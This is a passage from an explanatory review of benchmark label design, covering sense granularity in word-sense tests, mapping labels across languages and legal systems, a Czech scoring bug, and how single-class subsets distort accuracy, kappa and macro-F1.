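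The final set has 4,861 items. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, 95.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 94.9%. Philippov and colleagues found no significant difference among the three after correcting for multiple comparisons. The label corrections raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points. Some of this gain could come from how labels were selected for review, since the lexicographers could change only labels that GPT-5.5 had mostly rejected. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points. Nobody reviewed the other 4,554 labels, so any errors that GPT-5.5 shares with the old key remain.

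The lexicographers often disagreed with one another. Philippov and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. The observed agreement is the average share of pairs of raters who chose the same category. For the three possible pairs, it was 57.3%, 46.8% and 59.0%, an average of 54.4%. Expected agreement was only about 1.5%, because the calculation treats every sense of every word as a separate category. So

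κ = (0.544 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015) = 0.537

All three professionals gave the same answer on 35.5% of the 363 flagged items. If professionals with the same dictionary and the same sentence disagree this often, many of these items have no fine label that would justify exact-match scoring. The flagged items are 7% of the original set and were hard by design, so the figure does not show how well experts would agree on the rest.

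### Four coarse inventories and a random control

Philippov and colleagues next regraded the same answers, from both people and models, with four coarser inventories that merge WordNet senses into broader groups. Accuracy in the table is averaged over GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test.

| Inventory | Categories per word | Lexicographers' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Models' accuracy on hard items |
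|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet senses (fine) | 5.50 | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Glite | 3.34 | 0.740 | 87.0% |
| CSI | 4.40 | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| WordNet supersenses | 2.86 | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Agreement and accuracy rose with all four. Under Glite, 42.7% of the items on which the lexicographers had disagreed became unanimous. One was the word "say" in a quotation from a scientist. The lexicographers were split between senses for speaking aloud and for stating an opinion, and the text does not show whether the scientist spoke or wrote. Glite puts these senses in one category.

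As the proof shows, merging senses cannot lower accuracy or raw agreement between people. To measure how much improvement any merging would produce, the researchers drew 1,000 random groupings for each word, with the same number and sizes of groups as Glite's. Random merging raised the three models' accuracy on the hard items by 9.2 to 9.8 points on average, while Glite raised it by 19.2 to 21.8. Fleiss' kappa rose by 0.093 on average with random groups and by 0.203 with Glite. None of the 1,000 random groupings matched Glite on any of these measures. About half of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer categories, and the rest comes from merging the senses that people and models confuse.

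CSI, a public inventory, passed the same kind of test against a random control, but the paper reports no such control for the other two inventories. A control matters most for WordNet Domains, because its rise in kappa of 0.038 is smaller than the average rise for random groups the same sizes as Glite's. The comparison is rough because Domains has different group sizes and uses the same categories for many words, which increases the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa.

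Fewer categories also make chance agreement more likely when people choose among the senses of a single word. When Philippov and colleagues recalculated expected agreement from each item's own list of senses, the lexicographers' kappa rose under Glite from 0.43 to 0.60, a slightly smaller increase than before but still a large one.

The paper discloses that most of its authors work for the company that owns Glite and uses it in a product for language learners, and that one of the three lexicographers is also an author. Glite produced the best figures in the table even though it has more categories per word than supersenses or Domains, so excessive merging does not explain its lead. According to the paper, Glite also matches the sense divisions of five professional dictionaries more closely than the public inventories do (76.5%, against 72.9% for CSI and about 58% for the other two). Readers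 who distrust Glite can use the CSI row, which supports the same conclusion with a smaller effect.

Granularity also determined whether the models seemed as good as the experts. With fine senses, the average kappa between a lexicographer and a model was about 0.55, significantly below the 0.60 between two lexicographers. With Glite, both averages were 0.81, and the difference was not significant under any coarse inventory. The fine comparison is a little unfair to the models because the 307 items were kept in the test for having at least two lexicographers agree on them, which raises the experts' agreement with one another.

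The ranking of models hardly changed. Rank correlations between fine and coarse scores were 0.92 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. Of two systems built specially for this task, SANDWiCH leads ConSeC by 85.2% to 84.9% on fine senses but trails it by 93.4% to 93.9% under Glite. These gaps are only about 15 and 24 items, so chance could explain them. From these scores, w, the share of fine-sense errors that disappear under coarse labels, is about 55% for SANDWiCH and 60% for ConSeC.

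### From 4,106 categories to 22

Glite's designers grouped senses by meaning, and the researchers then tested whether the groups matched the senses that experts confuse. For the Ukrainian benchmark, Ovcharov used keywords to sort the register's 4,106 categories into 22 subject groups, such as contracts, theft, family, property and violence, with an average of 187 categories in each. Some reduction was unavoidable because the test has only 1,871 decisions, so most of the original categories would have had none.

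Using keywords to assign register categories to groups is risky. A category for dividing property between spouses, for example, would fit both "family" and "property", but the keyword list would have to put it in one of them. A model that chose the other group would be marked wrong even if it had understood the case. Assigning a category to the wrong group also affects every decision in that category.

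Without worked examples, the seven large models score 44% to 51%, well above the majority baseline of 31%, so they clearly recognise something about the subject of a case. Their shortfall is harder to interpret because some of the labels may be wrong. If all the labels are right, even the best model misjudges about half of the cases. If the 42% of labels that Claude rejected in the small check described earlier are wrong and typical of the whole set, a perfect model would score 58%, only 7 points more than the best one. The score measures agreement with one keyword list, so it mixes knowledge of the law with success in guessing where the list's categories begin and end. Three worked examples raised the seven scores by 2 to 6 points, as one would expect if the models were learning those boundaries, although examples can help for other reasons.

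Ovcharov could improve the labels without rereading any decisions by having lawyers check the map, starting with the most common register categories. The lawyers could mark categories that belong in two groups, and the scoring program could then accept either group as correct.

Experts can design coarse categories for a particular purpose, as in one Finnish project. In *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation*, Laato, Schroderus and colleagues (2026) had to classify almost 72,000 names of hobbies and organisations from interviews with families displaced by the Second World War. They wanted to study how social integration affects health, so they classified each name by type (sometimes more than one), group size, regularity and physical intensity. Four annotators, two of them experts in the field, labelled 50 names at a time and revised the categories after each of five rounds. On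 the final 200 names, the average Cohen's kappa between two annotators was about 0.7. After this, the team had a language model label the whole collection.

The average hides weak agreement on physical intensity, which was just 0.58 on the 150 names in the final test. Users of the data at least know which of the four labels to trust least, whereas users of the 22 Ukrainian groups have no comparable figure from human annotators.

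### Reproducible labels and useful labels

Supporters of coarse labels can cite lexEN. If experts cannot reproduce a distinction, a model's failure to reproduce it is not evidence of poor understanding, and its success may only mean that it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answer key. Coarse labels remove many of these doubtful distinctions from the score.

But fine labels are not always hard to reproduce, and users may need them. Customs authorities classify goods with numerical codes. The first six digits are the same internationally, and each country chooses the rest. *ATLAS* (2025) tests models on 200 US customs rulings and counts an answer as fully correct only if all ten digits match, because an importer needs the complete code to clear customs. The best model got all ten digits right for 40% of the products. A score based on six digits would be a poor measure of how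 often the importer could use the answer.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) presents a system that classifies products under the Chinese tariff, and tests it on 632 products labelled with US codes. Only the first six digits of a code apply in both countries, so the paper reports accuracy at four and six digits and ignores the rest. Six digits are therefore the right level of detail for a Chinese importer using this answer key, but not for an American one.

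Fine labels also expose weaknesses that coarse ones hide. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested InternVL3, a model that processes images and text, on photographs of birds. On multiple-choice questions, the model identified the class (bird or insect, for example) in 99.8% of cases, the genus in 90.8% and the species in 61.2%. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, where chance is 50%. Each level used new questions, and the wrong options became more similar as the labels became finer, so finer labels do not alone explain the drop. Still, the 99.8% score would not help someone judge whether the model could identify endangered albatrosses for a count.

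Another argument for fine labels is that they can separate models more widely. On lexEN, GPT-5.5 leads the older GPT-4o-mini by 12.9 points with fine senses and by 6.4 with Glite. The best three models are within 0.7 points of each other on fine senses and within 0.1 on coarse ones. But wider gaps are useful only if the finer distinctions are real, because splitting every category at random could also spread out the scores and the added differences would be meaningless.

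Users sometimes need a distinction that experts cannot make from the text. The remedy is to give the experts better evidence, such as context that shows whether a scientist spoke or wrote. Making the labels coarser would only hide the problem. Labels can be merged without losing anything useful if nobody needs the distinction, as is usually the case with the two senses of "however".

### Scoring at both levels

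Designers often do not have to choose a single level. If they collect fine labels and publish a map to coarse ones, anyone can score the same answers at both levels, as Philippov and colleagues did, but fine labels cannot be recovered from coarse ones alone. Comparing the two scores also helps identify the kind of errors a model makes. GPT-5.5's error rate on lexEN falls from 4.4% to 1.3% under Glite, so about 70% of its errors come from confusing senses within one group.

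Some evaluators prefer a single score that gives partial credit for near misses. *Tagger Evaluation Given Hierarchical Tag Sets* develops this idea for word senses arranged in a hierarchy, building on earlier work by Resnik and Yarowsky. In one example, all four systems get zero credit for the word "interest" under exact match, but a graded score can distinguish between them. The paper also adapts kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, to such hierarchies so that it too gives partial credit for near misses.

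With two levels, the simplest version gives a credit of λ, between 0 and 1, for a wrong answer in the right group:

score = fine accuracy + λ × (coarse accuracy − fine accuracy)

For the two models in the earlier example, the scores are 0.80 and 0.70 + 0.30λ. These are equal at λ = 1/3, so the first model ranks higher if a near miss earns a quarter of a point, and the second ranks higher if it earns half a point. For SANDWiCH and ConSeC, the order changes at a λ of about 0.38. The data cannot determine λ, because λ expresses how useful a near miss is to a particular user. An American importer might set it at 0 for a code with only six correct digits, while a statistician who groups goods by their six-digit codes would set it at 1.

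*ATLAS* also reports the average number of correct digits, another form of partial credit. This average weights every digit equally, though a wrong first digit puts a product in a different part of the tariff and a wrong last digit may change only its national subdivision. Reporting accuracy separately for fine and coarse labels lets readers apply their own weights.

Designers must also keep each annotator's original choice for the coarse score to be complete. For the phrase "fundamental insights" in one lexEN item, one lexicographer chose the sense "involving basic facts or principles", another chose "far-reaching", and the third thought that both fitted perfectly. The item had no majority and was dropped from the test set, although all the chosen senses belong to the same Glite category. Applying the coarse map to each choice before looking for a majority would have kept the item in the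 coarse test.

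## Mapping different groups to one label scheme

Countries, languages and datasets rarely use the same categories. To combine their data, designers map the different categories onto a single set, called a harmonised label scheme. They can then train one model on data from many sources, or test whether a model that works in English also works in Urdu.

Comparing scores across groups under one label scheme assumes that each category means the same thing in every group, that annotators apply it at the same threshold, and that they can assign it in every group. If annotators in one country call any slur "hate" while those in another use the word only for threats, a model that behaves identically in both countries will get different scores.

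### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who give the same questionnaire in several countries call this requirement measurement invariance. They usually model the answer to a question as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the question is meant to measure, such as trust in strangers. The loading is how strongly answers depend on the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer of someone with an average amount of it. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three levels of invariance:

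- **Configural:** the same questions measure the trait in every group.
- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things, such as age.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal too, which researchers need before they compare averages.

Suppose people in two countries trust strangers equally, but politeness raises the intercept, and therefore the average answer, by half a point in one of them. A reader comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that people in that country are more trusting.

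For ordered categories such as "normal", "offensive" and "hateful", thresholds take the place of intercepts. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), comparisons between groups cannot be interpreted until someone has shown that the thresholds are equal, and similar category names are not enough.

Even items with the same answer key can fail this requirement. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined two benchmarks translated from English, MGSM (school mathematics) and Global MMLU (general knowledge). They gave the items to just over 100 models and estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language. Models may be weaker overall in Swahili than in English, so the researchers used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks to put the languages on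 a common scale. They then checked whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU items had shifted significantly. Counting the anchor items as stable lowers these figures to about 36% and 24% of all items. A model with a 50% chance of answering a shifted item correctly in English typically has a chance nearer 12% or 88% in the other language, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

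### Is an offensive post hate speech?

The problem is worse when the groups also have different label schemes. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher et al., 2025) reviews 28 English datasets on hate speech and related subjects. Researchers mostly agree that hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, but disagree about whether the group has to be a protected minority. The same label can therefore mean different things in different datasets, which makes models harder to compare.

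Two studies treated offensive posts in opposite ways. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) combined 16 datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese under two labels, "hate" and "neutral". Three of the datasets had separate categories for hateful and offensive posts, and the study merged both into "hate". It did the same with the two kinds of abuse in a fourth dataset. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) covered 14 languages. It put only posts labelled as hate speech in the "hate" class and counted everything else, including offensive and abusive posts, as non-hate.

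Suppose a test has 100 hateful posts, 200 that are merely offensive and 700 neutral ones. A broad model flags the first 300. If offensive posts count as hate, all of its answers are correct. If they count as non-hate, it is right about the 100 hateful and the 700 neutral posts and wrong about the other 200:

(100 + 700) / 1,000 = 80%

A strict model that flags only the 100 hateful posts has the opposite results.

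| | Offensive counts as hate | Offensive counts as non-hate |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled "hate" | 300 | 100 |
| Majority baseline | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the broad model | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the strict model | 80% | 100% |

The mapping decides which model is better. Under the second mapping, the broad model even falls below a program that never flags anything.

Applying one rule to every dataset does not make the thresholds equal, because the rule changes labels only where annotators had an "offensive" category. Twelve of the 16 datasets that Dang and colleagues used had two labels from the start. A second country might have the same mix of posts, but annotators who could choose only "hate" or "non-hate" and who put the 200 offensive posts under "non-hate". Merging "offensive" into "hate" would then give 300 hateful posts in the first country and 100 in the second. The broad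 model would score 100% in the first and 80% in the second, although it classified posts the same way in both. Counting offensive posts as non-hate would give it 80% in both. If the second country's annotators had instead put the offensive posts under "hate", merging would give equal scores, and counting offensive posts as non-hate would create a false gap.

Dang and colleagues warn that merging labels may inflate recall on some datasets and blur the differences between phenomena. After their merging, 83% of the posts in one dataset, AHSD, count as hate, compared with 6% in a Chilean dataset. Their results also suggest that "hate" does not mean the same thing in every dataset. Further training on the human labels of seven of the datasets raised Qwen2.5-14B's macro-F1 over all 16 test sets from 67.8% to 76.1%, but lowered it on AHSD from 84.9% to 74.9%. The model may have learned a narrower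 meaning of "hate" than the one in AHSD, though the datasets also differ in topic and in how common hate is.

The narrower rule also has problems. Most of the 13 definitions that Bokaei and colleagues list are about attacks on people for their identity, but the Urdu definition also covers profanity and vulgar insults. One of the Urdu labels is "Hate-Offensive", which no rule can split into hateful and merely offensive posts. The Persian scheme has a separate label for violence, so a post with only that label would count as non-hate, even though the Turkish definition of hate explicitly includes threats and incitement to violence.

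These differences matter for the study's main finding. Bokaei and colleagues trained a model on each language and tested it on all the others. Of the three factors they measured, similarity between the languages best predicted success, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They did not measure similarity between the label schemes, and they list annotation schemes among the influences they could only partly control. English and French, for instance, transfer well to each other (macro-F1 of 78%). The similarity of the two languages could explain this, but so could their labels and definition, which are identical in the study's table.

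A reasonable argument for merging the hateful and offensive categories is that annotators often can't distinguish them consistently. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a model had disagreed with the label. They found problems with 335 of the labels, including an inconsistent boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech". Merging the two categories removes that boundary from the score, but it doesn't correct another problem they found, which was that annotators had labelled insults against identity groups as "normal".

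### A subtask that researchers declined to map

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on OLID, an English dataset, and tests it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. OLID has three subtasks, in which annotators decide whether a post is offensive, whether the offence has a target, and whether the target is an individual, a group or something else.

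For the subtask on offensiveness, Ren and colleagues mapped every MLMA post to "offensive" unless its only label was "normal". They also mapped the types of target. They left out the subtask on whether a post has a target, because MLMA's posts came from searches for keywords about identity. Nearly every post therefore has a target, and the dataset has no real examples of general swearing. Ren and colleagues would have had to invent the "untargeted" class, and they expected that to add label noise.

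The offensiveness subtask shows how far scores can fall even where a mapping looks easy. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Both sets are in English, so Ren and colleagues call this 0.364 drop the dataset effect. The score fell by a further 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic, which they call the language effect.

In all three languages, the classifier did worse than a baseline that labels every post offensive. In English, 88.2% of the test posts are labeled offensive, so the baseline has an F1 of 0.94 on the offensive class and 0 on the other, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Its macro-F1 is 0.44 for French and 0.42 for Arabic, where the classifier scored 0.366 and 0.254. The classifier must have labeled many posts inoffensive that are offensive under the mapped labels. This fits the paper's explanation that OLID's annotators looked for open profanity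 and insults, while MLMA also covers indirect discrimination without swear words.

The split between dataset and language effects is less certain than it appears. It assumes that changing datasets lowers macro-F1 by as much in French and Arabic as in English, but macro-F1 depends on the share of inoffensive posts, which is 11.8% in English and 27.3% in Arabic. The dataset effect also includes any effect of the mapping itself, which, for example, counts posts labelled only "disrespectful" as offensive.

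### One task name, several questions

In the European court benchmark, Ovcharov gave the tasks the same names and definitions in every country but took the answer options from each registry. As a result, the "court type" task measures different things in different countries.

| Country | What the options distinguish | Options offered | Options that occur | Kappa of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
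| France | level of court | 3 | 3 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Netherlands | level and type of procedure | 6 | 6 | 0.78–0.96 |
| Lithuania | type of case | 4 | 4 | 0.64–0.98 |
| Poland | mainly branch of the courts | 6 | 3 | 0.33–0.43 |

The Polish and French questions differ, and kappa does not correct for that difference, so the Polish figures do not show that models understand Polish courts less well than French ones. Some of the errors may come from the label names, because two of the three Polish labels that occur are "common" and "ordinary", and English texts use both words for the same general courts.

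Rulings with the same label can also come from courts that do different things. In the French task on case outcomes, 93% of the decisions come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not judge the facts again. Predicting its rulings from the facts is a different and probably harder task than predicting whether a first-instance court will grant a claim. The best score on French outcomes was 44%, and Nemotron Super 3 reached 62% on the Ukrainian ones, but this gap is weak evidence of how well models know either country's law.

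Ovcharov measured the effect of court level by identifying the court that issued each decision and comparing levels within the same label. This ensured that a different mix of labels at each level could not explain the differences. The table gives these differences averaged over nine models.

| Task | Courts compared | Decisions | Difference in accuracy | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
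| French outcomes | appeal against highest | 59 and 209 | −13.9 points | no (p = 0.06) |
| Dutch subject areas | appeal against first instance | 145 and 694 | −12.7 | yes |
| Dutch subject areas | highest against first instance | 147 and 694 | +1.4 | no |
| Lithuanian case types | appeal against first instance | 203 and 494 | +5.9 | yes |
| Lithuanian case types | highest against first instance | 167 and 620 | +2.3 | yes |

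Higher courts are not simply harder, since the effects go in both directions. But a country's score depends on which courts its sample happens to contain. About 15% of the Dutch decisions in the subject-area task come from courts of appeal, compared with 89% of the French ones. If the Dutch sample had the French share and the gap of 12.7 points stayed the same, Dutch accuracy would fall by about

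(0.89 − 0.15) × 12.7 = 9 points

without any change in the models.

### Correct Czech answers marked wrong

The same scoring program can also treat languages unequally. An earlier version of the court benchmark stored its labels without accents, such as *usneseni* for the Czech *usnesení* (a procedural resolution) and *nalez* for *nález* (a judgment on the merits). The program did not remove accents from replies before comparing them with the labels. Five of the seven models tested at the time answered in correct Czech spelling, and the program marked those answers wrong.

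Ovcharov had published accuracies of 0.3% to 74.8% for identifying the form of Czech judgments. After the correction, they were 69.8% to 93.1%. The lowest score, 0.3%, is two correct answers out of 666, probably the two decisions labelled *stanovisko* (an opinion), the only one of the three Czech labels without an accent. In French, where the fault affected *arrêt*, the scores of two models changed by up to 9 points. The fault did not affect Polish or Dutch because none of their labels for this task has an accent.

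The defect had produced several findings, which Ovcharov retracted:

- Nemotron Super 3 had appeared to be the clear leader on the Czech task.
- The Czech labels had seemed unintelligible to models without worked examples.
- Worked examples had appeared to raise Czech accuracy by an average of 35.8 points. The corrected figure is a loss of 1.9 points. The examples had probably taught the models the unaccented spelling.
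- Ukrainian examples had also seemed to help with Czech decisions, when in fact they lowered accuracy.
- Examples had seemed to help most where models had the most room to improve. The correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.18, which is not significant.

All of these had looked like facts about the Czech language or the models. An earlier workshop version had the same fault, which Ovcharov found in a later audit of the scoring code. A simple comparison with the score for always giving the same answer, which is 50% on this task, would have revealed the problem much sooner. A capable model that scores 0.3% is almost certainly answering in a form the scoring code does not recognise.

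### What designers can do

The easiest remedy is to publish the mapping along with the original labels. Anyone who disagrees with a conversion can then redo it, as they can with Ovcharov's data. Other people can also find where the categories differ, though publishing the mapping does not make them equivalent.

Evaluators who have the original labels can score the same answers under every defensible mapping. In the example with 1,000 posts, they would report 100% and 80% for the broad model and 80% and 100% for the strict one, and readers would see that the ranking depends on the definition of hate. If one model led under both mappings, the ranking would not depend on which definition was used. Evaluators can't make this comparison with datasets that never had more than two labels, because they can't separate out the offensive posts.

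People then have to relabel the posts. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual benchmark on hate speech and moral reasoning, relabeled English tweets from two older datasets that had used broader definitions than the benchmark's Italian data. Under the common definition, 310 of the tweets were hate speech and 394 were not. Relabeling makes the labels' meanings more similar across datasets, but annotators in different languages may still apply the same definition more or less strictly.

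If groups differ in composition, evaluators can give each type of item the same weight in every group:

matched score = sum over court levels of (common weight × accuracy at that level)

Ovcharov names a sample balanced by court level as the next step for the tasks on outcomes and subject areas. Reweighting the existing sample is a poor substitute because some court levels have few decisions. Only 59 of the 810 decisions in the French outcome task come from courts of appeal. If they had a weight of one half in the score, they alone would add a margin of error of about 6 points either way at an accuracy of 40%, compared with 3.4 points for a simple average over all 810. Court levels also can't be matched where the groups have none in common. In the task on the form of judgments, all the Czech decisions come from the Constitutional Court, and none of the French ones come from a constitutional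 court.

The remaining option is not to compare the groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* states the psychologists' rule that scores cannot be compared when the questions or the traits differ between groups. Ren and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the subtask they left unmapped. Ovcharov makes no cross-country claims about subject areas, where 3 to 10 categories occur depending on the country, or about cited laws, which the registries record differently.

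Some researchers find strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Welzel's index from international surveys. Welzel rejects the invariance requirement, and Sokolov has shown that most of the index does not meet it across countries. Evaluators could compare very little if they accepted only perfectly equivalent measures.

One compromise is to estimate how large a gap the known differences could produce. In the Dutch example, the mix of courts alone could account for about 9 points, so a 5-point gap between two countries on subject areas would not show that models handle one country's law better. A 30-point gap would need another explanation, which might still be a difference in the categories.

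Evaluators who decline to compare countries can still compare models within a country. All nine models answered the same Polish decisions with the same options, so their results on those decisions are comparable, even if nobody can say whether Polish decisions are harder for them than French ones.

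## Subsets with one class or almost one class

Comparing models within one country doesn't help if all the decisions from that country have the same label. A subset is degenerate if it contains only one class, so that a program that always answers with that class scores 100%. It is nearly degenerate if one class dominates, or if the other classes have so few items that a few answers determine the score on them.

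### How filtering leaves one class

The Czech court-type task in the European benchmark has three possible answers: constitutional court, supreme court and supreme administrative court. After Ovcharov filtered the decisions by date and length, only those of the Constitutional Court remained, so all 332 have the label "constitutional". All seven large models tested at the time scored 100%. The French task has the same number of decisions for each type of court, so the sampling program was probably set to draw equally from three Czech courts and found decisions from only one.

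These single-class subsets are unintended. Each filter has a sensible purpose, and a designer will notice the problem only by counting the labels after the last one. Random splitting can have the same effect. If 5% of items belong to a rare class, a random test set of 20 items has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

The Czech score of 100% is the recall for one class. It shows that the models recognise Constitutional Court decisions, but not whether they would also label a Supreme Court decision "constitutional". A low score would be more informative because it would show that a model made errors. Four small models averaged 15 points lower than the large ones on these decisions, though their errors may have been in the format of the answer rather than the choice of court.

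### What a free 100% does to an average

Suppose a model scores 99%, 90%, 56% and 90% on court types in four countries. These figures are only illustrative. The average is

(99 + 90 + 56 + 90) / 4 = 83.75%

Adding a fifth country with a degenerate 100% raises it to

(99 + 90 + 56 + 90 + 100) / 5 = 87%

The model has gained 3.25 points without showing any new ability. Weaker models gain more, because including a score of 100 in an average of M over k countries raises the average by (100 − M) / (k + 1). With four countries, a model at 60% gains 8 points and a model at 90% gains 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24.

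Subsets with one class or almost one class can also distort counts. In an earlier version of the paper, Ovcharov excluded the Czech subset from comparisons between countries but included it in some other results, such as the finding that worked examples lowered accuracy on court types in 8 of 35 combinations of model and country (23%). Seven of the 35 were Czech, and their accuracy was 100% with and without examples. Leaving them out gives 8 of 28 (29%).

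### Metrics when only one class occurs

Kappa, macro-F1 and similar measures are supposed to show when a test is easy, but they give strange results when there is only one class. The table compares a perfect model with one that gets 322 of the 332 Czech decisions right.

| Measure | 332 of 332 right | 322 of 332 right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Majority baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | undefined | 0 |
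| Macro-F1 over the one class that occurs | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Macro-F1 over the three classes offered, absent ones counted as 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Area under the ROC curve | undefined | undefined |

For the perfect model, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0. For the other model, every reference label is "constitutional" and so are 97% of the answers. Expected agreement is therefore 1 × 0.97 = 0.97, the same as observed agreement, and

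κ = (0.97 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = 0

A model that got only 3% right would also have a kappa of 0.

How software handles undefined kappas can affect an average. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the function *cohen_kappa_score* returns "nan" (not a number) by default and lets users choose a replacement. Suppose a model's kappas in four other countries are 0.98, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.86. If the model gets every Czech decision right, its Czech kappa is undefined, and a program that skips undefined values reports the average of the other four, 0.78. If it gets one wrong, its Czech kappa is 0 and the average of all five is 0.62.

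Macro-F1 depends on which classes the evaluator includes. In the Dutch task on subject areas, the prompt offers 11 categories, but only three occur. A perfect model has a macro-F1 of 100% over those three, but 27% over all 11 if absent ones count as zero. The first version of the European benchmark had a related fault. Its French answer key contained dozens of registry categories that the prompt never offered, so the scoring program averaged over 84 classes. Macro-F1 was between 4.5% and 5.0% over those classes, but between 42% and 46% over the ten that the models could choose.

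The area under the ROC curve (AUC) applies to models that score how likely each item is to belong to a class. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item from the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item from outside it, with ties counting one half. If every item has the same label, there are no such pairs to compare. In the forum question *roc auc score only one class present in y true*, the user bloop reports a scikit-learn error that occurred because some test sets contained only zeros.

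### When one class dominates

These measures are defined once a subset contains a second class, but they still depend heavily on the proportion of each class. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the items in each of two classes, A and B. The table shows its results for three different proportions of A and B.

| Measure | 50% A, 50% B | 95% A, 5% B | 100% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
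| Majority baseline | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 over both classes | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Share of its "B" answers that are right | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0 |

The model recognises both classes equally well in every column. A lower kappa in a country with a skewed sample is therefore weak evidence that a model handles that country's decisions worse.

In the Lithuanian task on subject areas, 566 of 961 decisions (59%) are "criminal". Always answering "criminal" would beat five of the seven large models, which scored between 53% and 58%. The results still provide information about the models, because their kappas range from 0.36 to 0.47, while the constant answer has a kappa of 0. Nemotron Super 3, the least accurate of the seven, matched 53% of the labels, when its mix of answers would have matched only about 27% by chance. Ovcharov once concluded that this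 cell provides almost no information about the models, which goes too far. The majority baseline uses the answer key to find the most common subject, while the models had to work out the subject of each decision without knowing that most were criminal.

The rare Lithuanian categories are much less informative. Only four decisions concern tax and three concern EU or international law, yet macro-F1 gives each of these categories as much weight as the 566 criminal cases. If a model finds two of the three EU decisions instead of one, and has no false positives, its F1 for that category rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This adds 3 points to its macro-F1 over ten categories.

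On case outcomes in Ovcharov's Ukrainian benchmark, the wrong kind of model ranked first because about 61% of the 800 decisions are "granted". The table gives results for three models tested without worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "granted" | about 61% | 12.7% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 62.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.5% | 40.6% |
| Nova Pro | 55.7% | 39.4% |

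Nemotron has the highest accuracy of all the models and the lowest macro-F1 of the seven large ones. It found 97% of the "granted" cases and none of the "guilty" ones. These figures imply that it got only about 7% or 8% of the decisions with any other outcome right. Nova Pro found 86% of the "guilty" cases, 62% of the "granted" and 43% of the "denied". Nemotron's zero recall on "guilty" cases could also mean that it classed convictions as "granted" because the court had accepted the prosecution's case. Counting its answers for those decisions would show whether it did.

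Ovcharov names Nova Pro as the best model on this task. Its macro-F1 (43.8%) is the highest with three worked examples, but Llama's is slightly higher without them. Ovcharov cites a significant McNemar test (p = 0.002) to support ranking Nova Pro above Nemotron. But McNemar's test compares accuracy, and Nemotron's is 6.6 points higher, so the result favours Nemotron. To test the difference in macro-F1, one could resample the 800 decisions with replacement many times and calculate both models' macro-F1 on each sample.

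High accuracy can also hide how imprecisely a test measures errors on a small class. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a content-moderation system on 790 items, divided into three groups by language. Accuracy is between 94% and 97% in every group. The system wrongly flags safe content 8 points more often among items with no clearly detected language than among English items. But the first group has only 12 safe items, and the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 5% to 45%. The published gap and interval correspond to 2 errors in 12, against 4 in 46 for English. With one error fewer, the group would have had a slightly lower rate than English, so the paper sensibly does not treat the gap as real.

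### When the label identifies the group

Even when every class has many items, a class can be impossible to separate from the group its items come from. In the Dutch task on the form of documents, all 499 opinions (*conclusie*) come from the Procurator General's office, while the 499 rulings (*uitspraak*) come from various courts. For other tasks, Ovcharov compared courts within one label, but this is impossible for opinions.

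Comparing the offices without regard to the label would be misleading. A model that always answers *uitspraak* would be 100% accurate on the courts' documents and 0% accurate on the Procurator General's. An analyst might conclude that the model has trouble with that office's style, when it has not distinguished between the documents. The office and the label vary together, so nobody can tell which explains the difference, a problem statisticians call confounding.

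Confounding also gives models a shortcut. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) proves that a scorer that uses only an item's group can reach an AUC of 1 if no group contains both labels. In the Dutch task, the name of the Procurator General's office survived masking and is enough for such a shortcut. Pooling the court-type tasks from the five countries outside Ukraine would create another. The label "constitutional" occurs only in the Czech sample, so a program that recognised Czech could assign that label without error.

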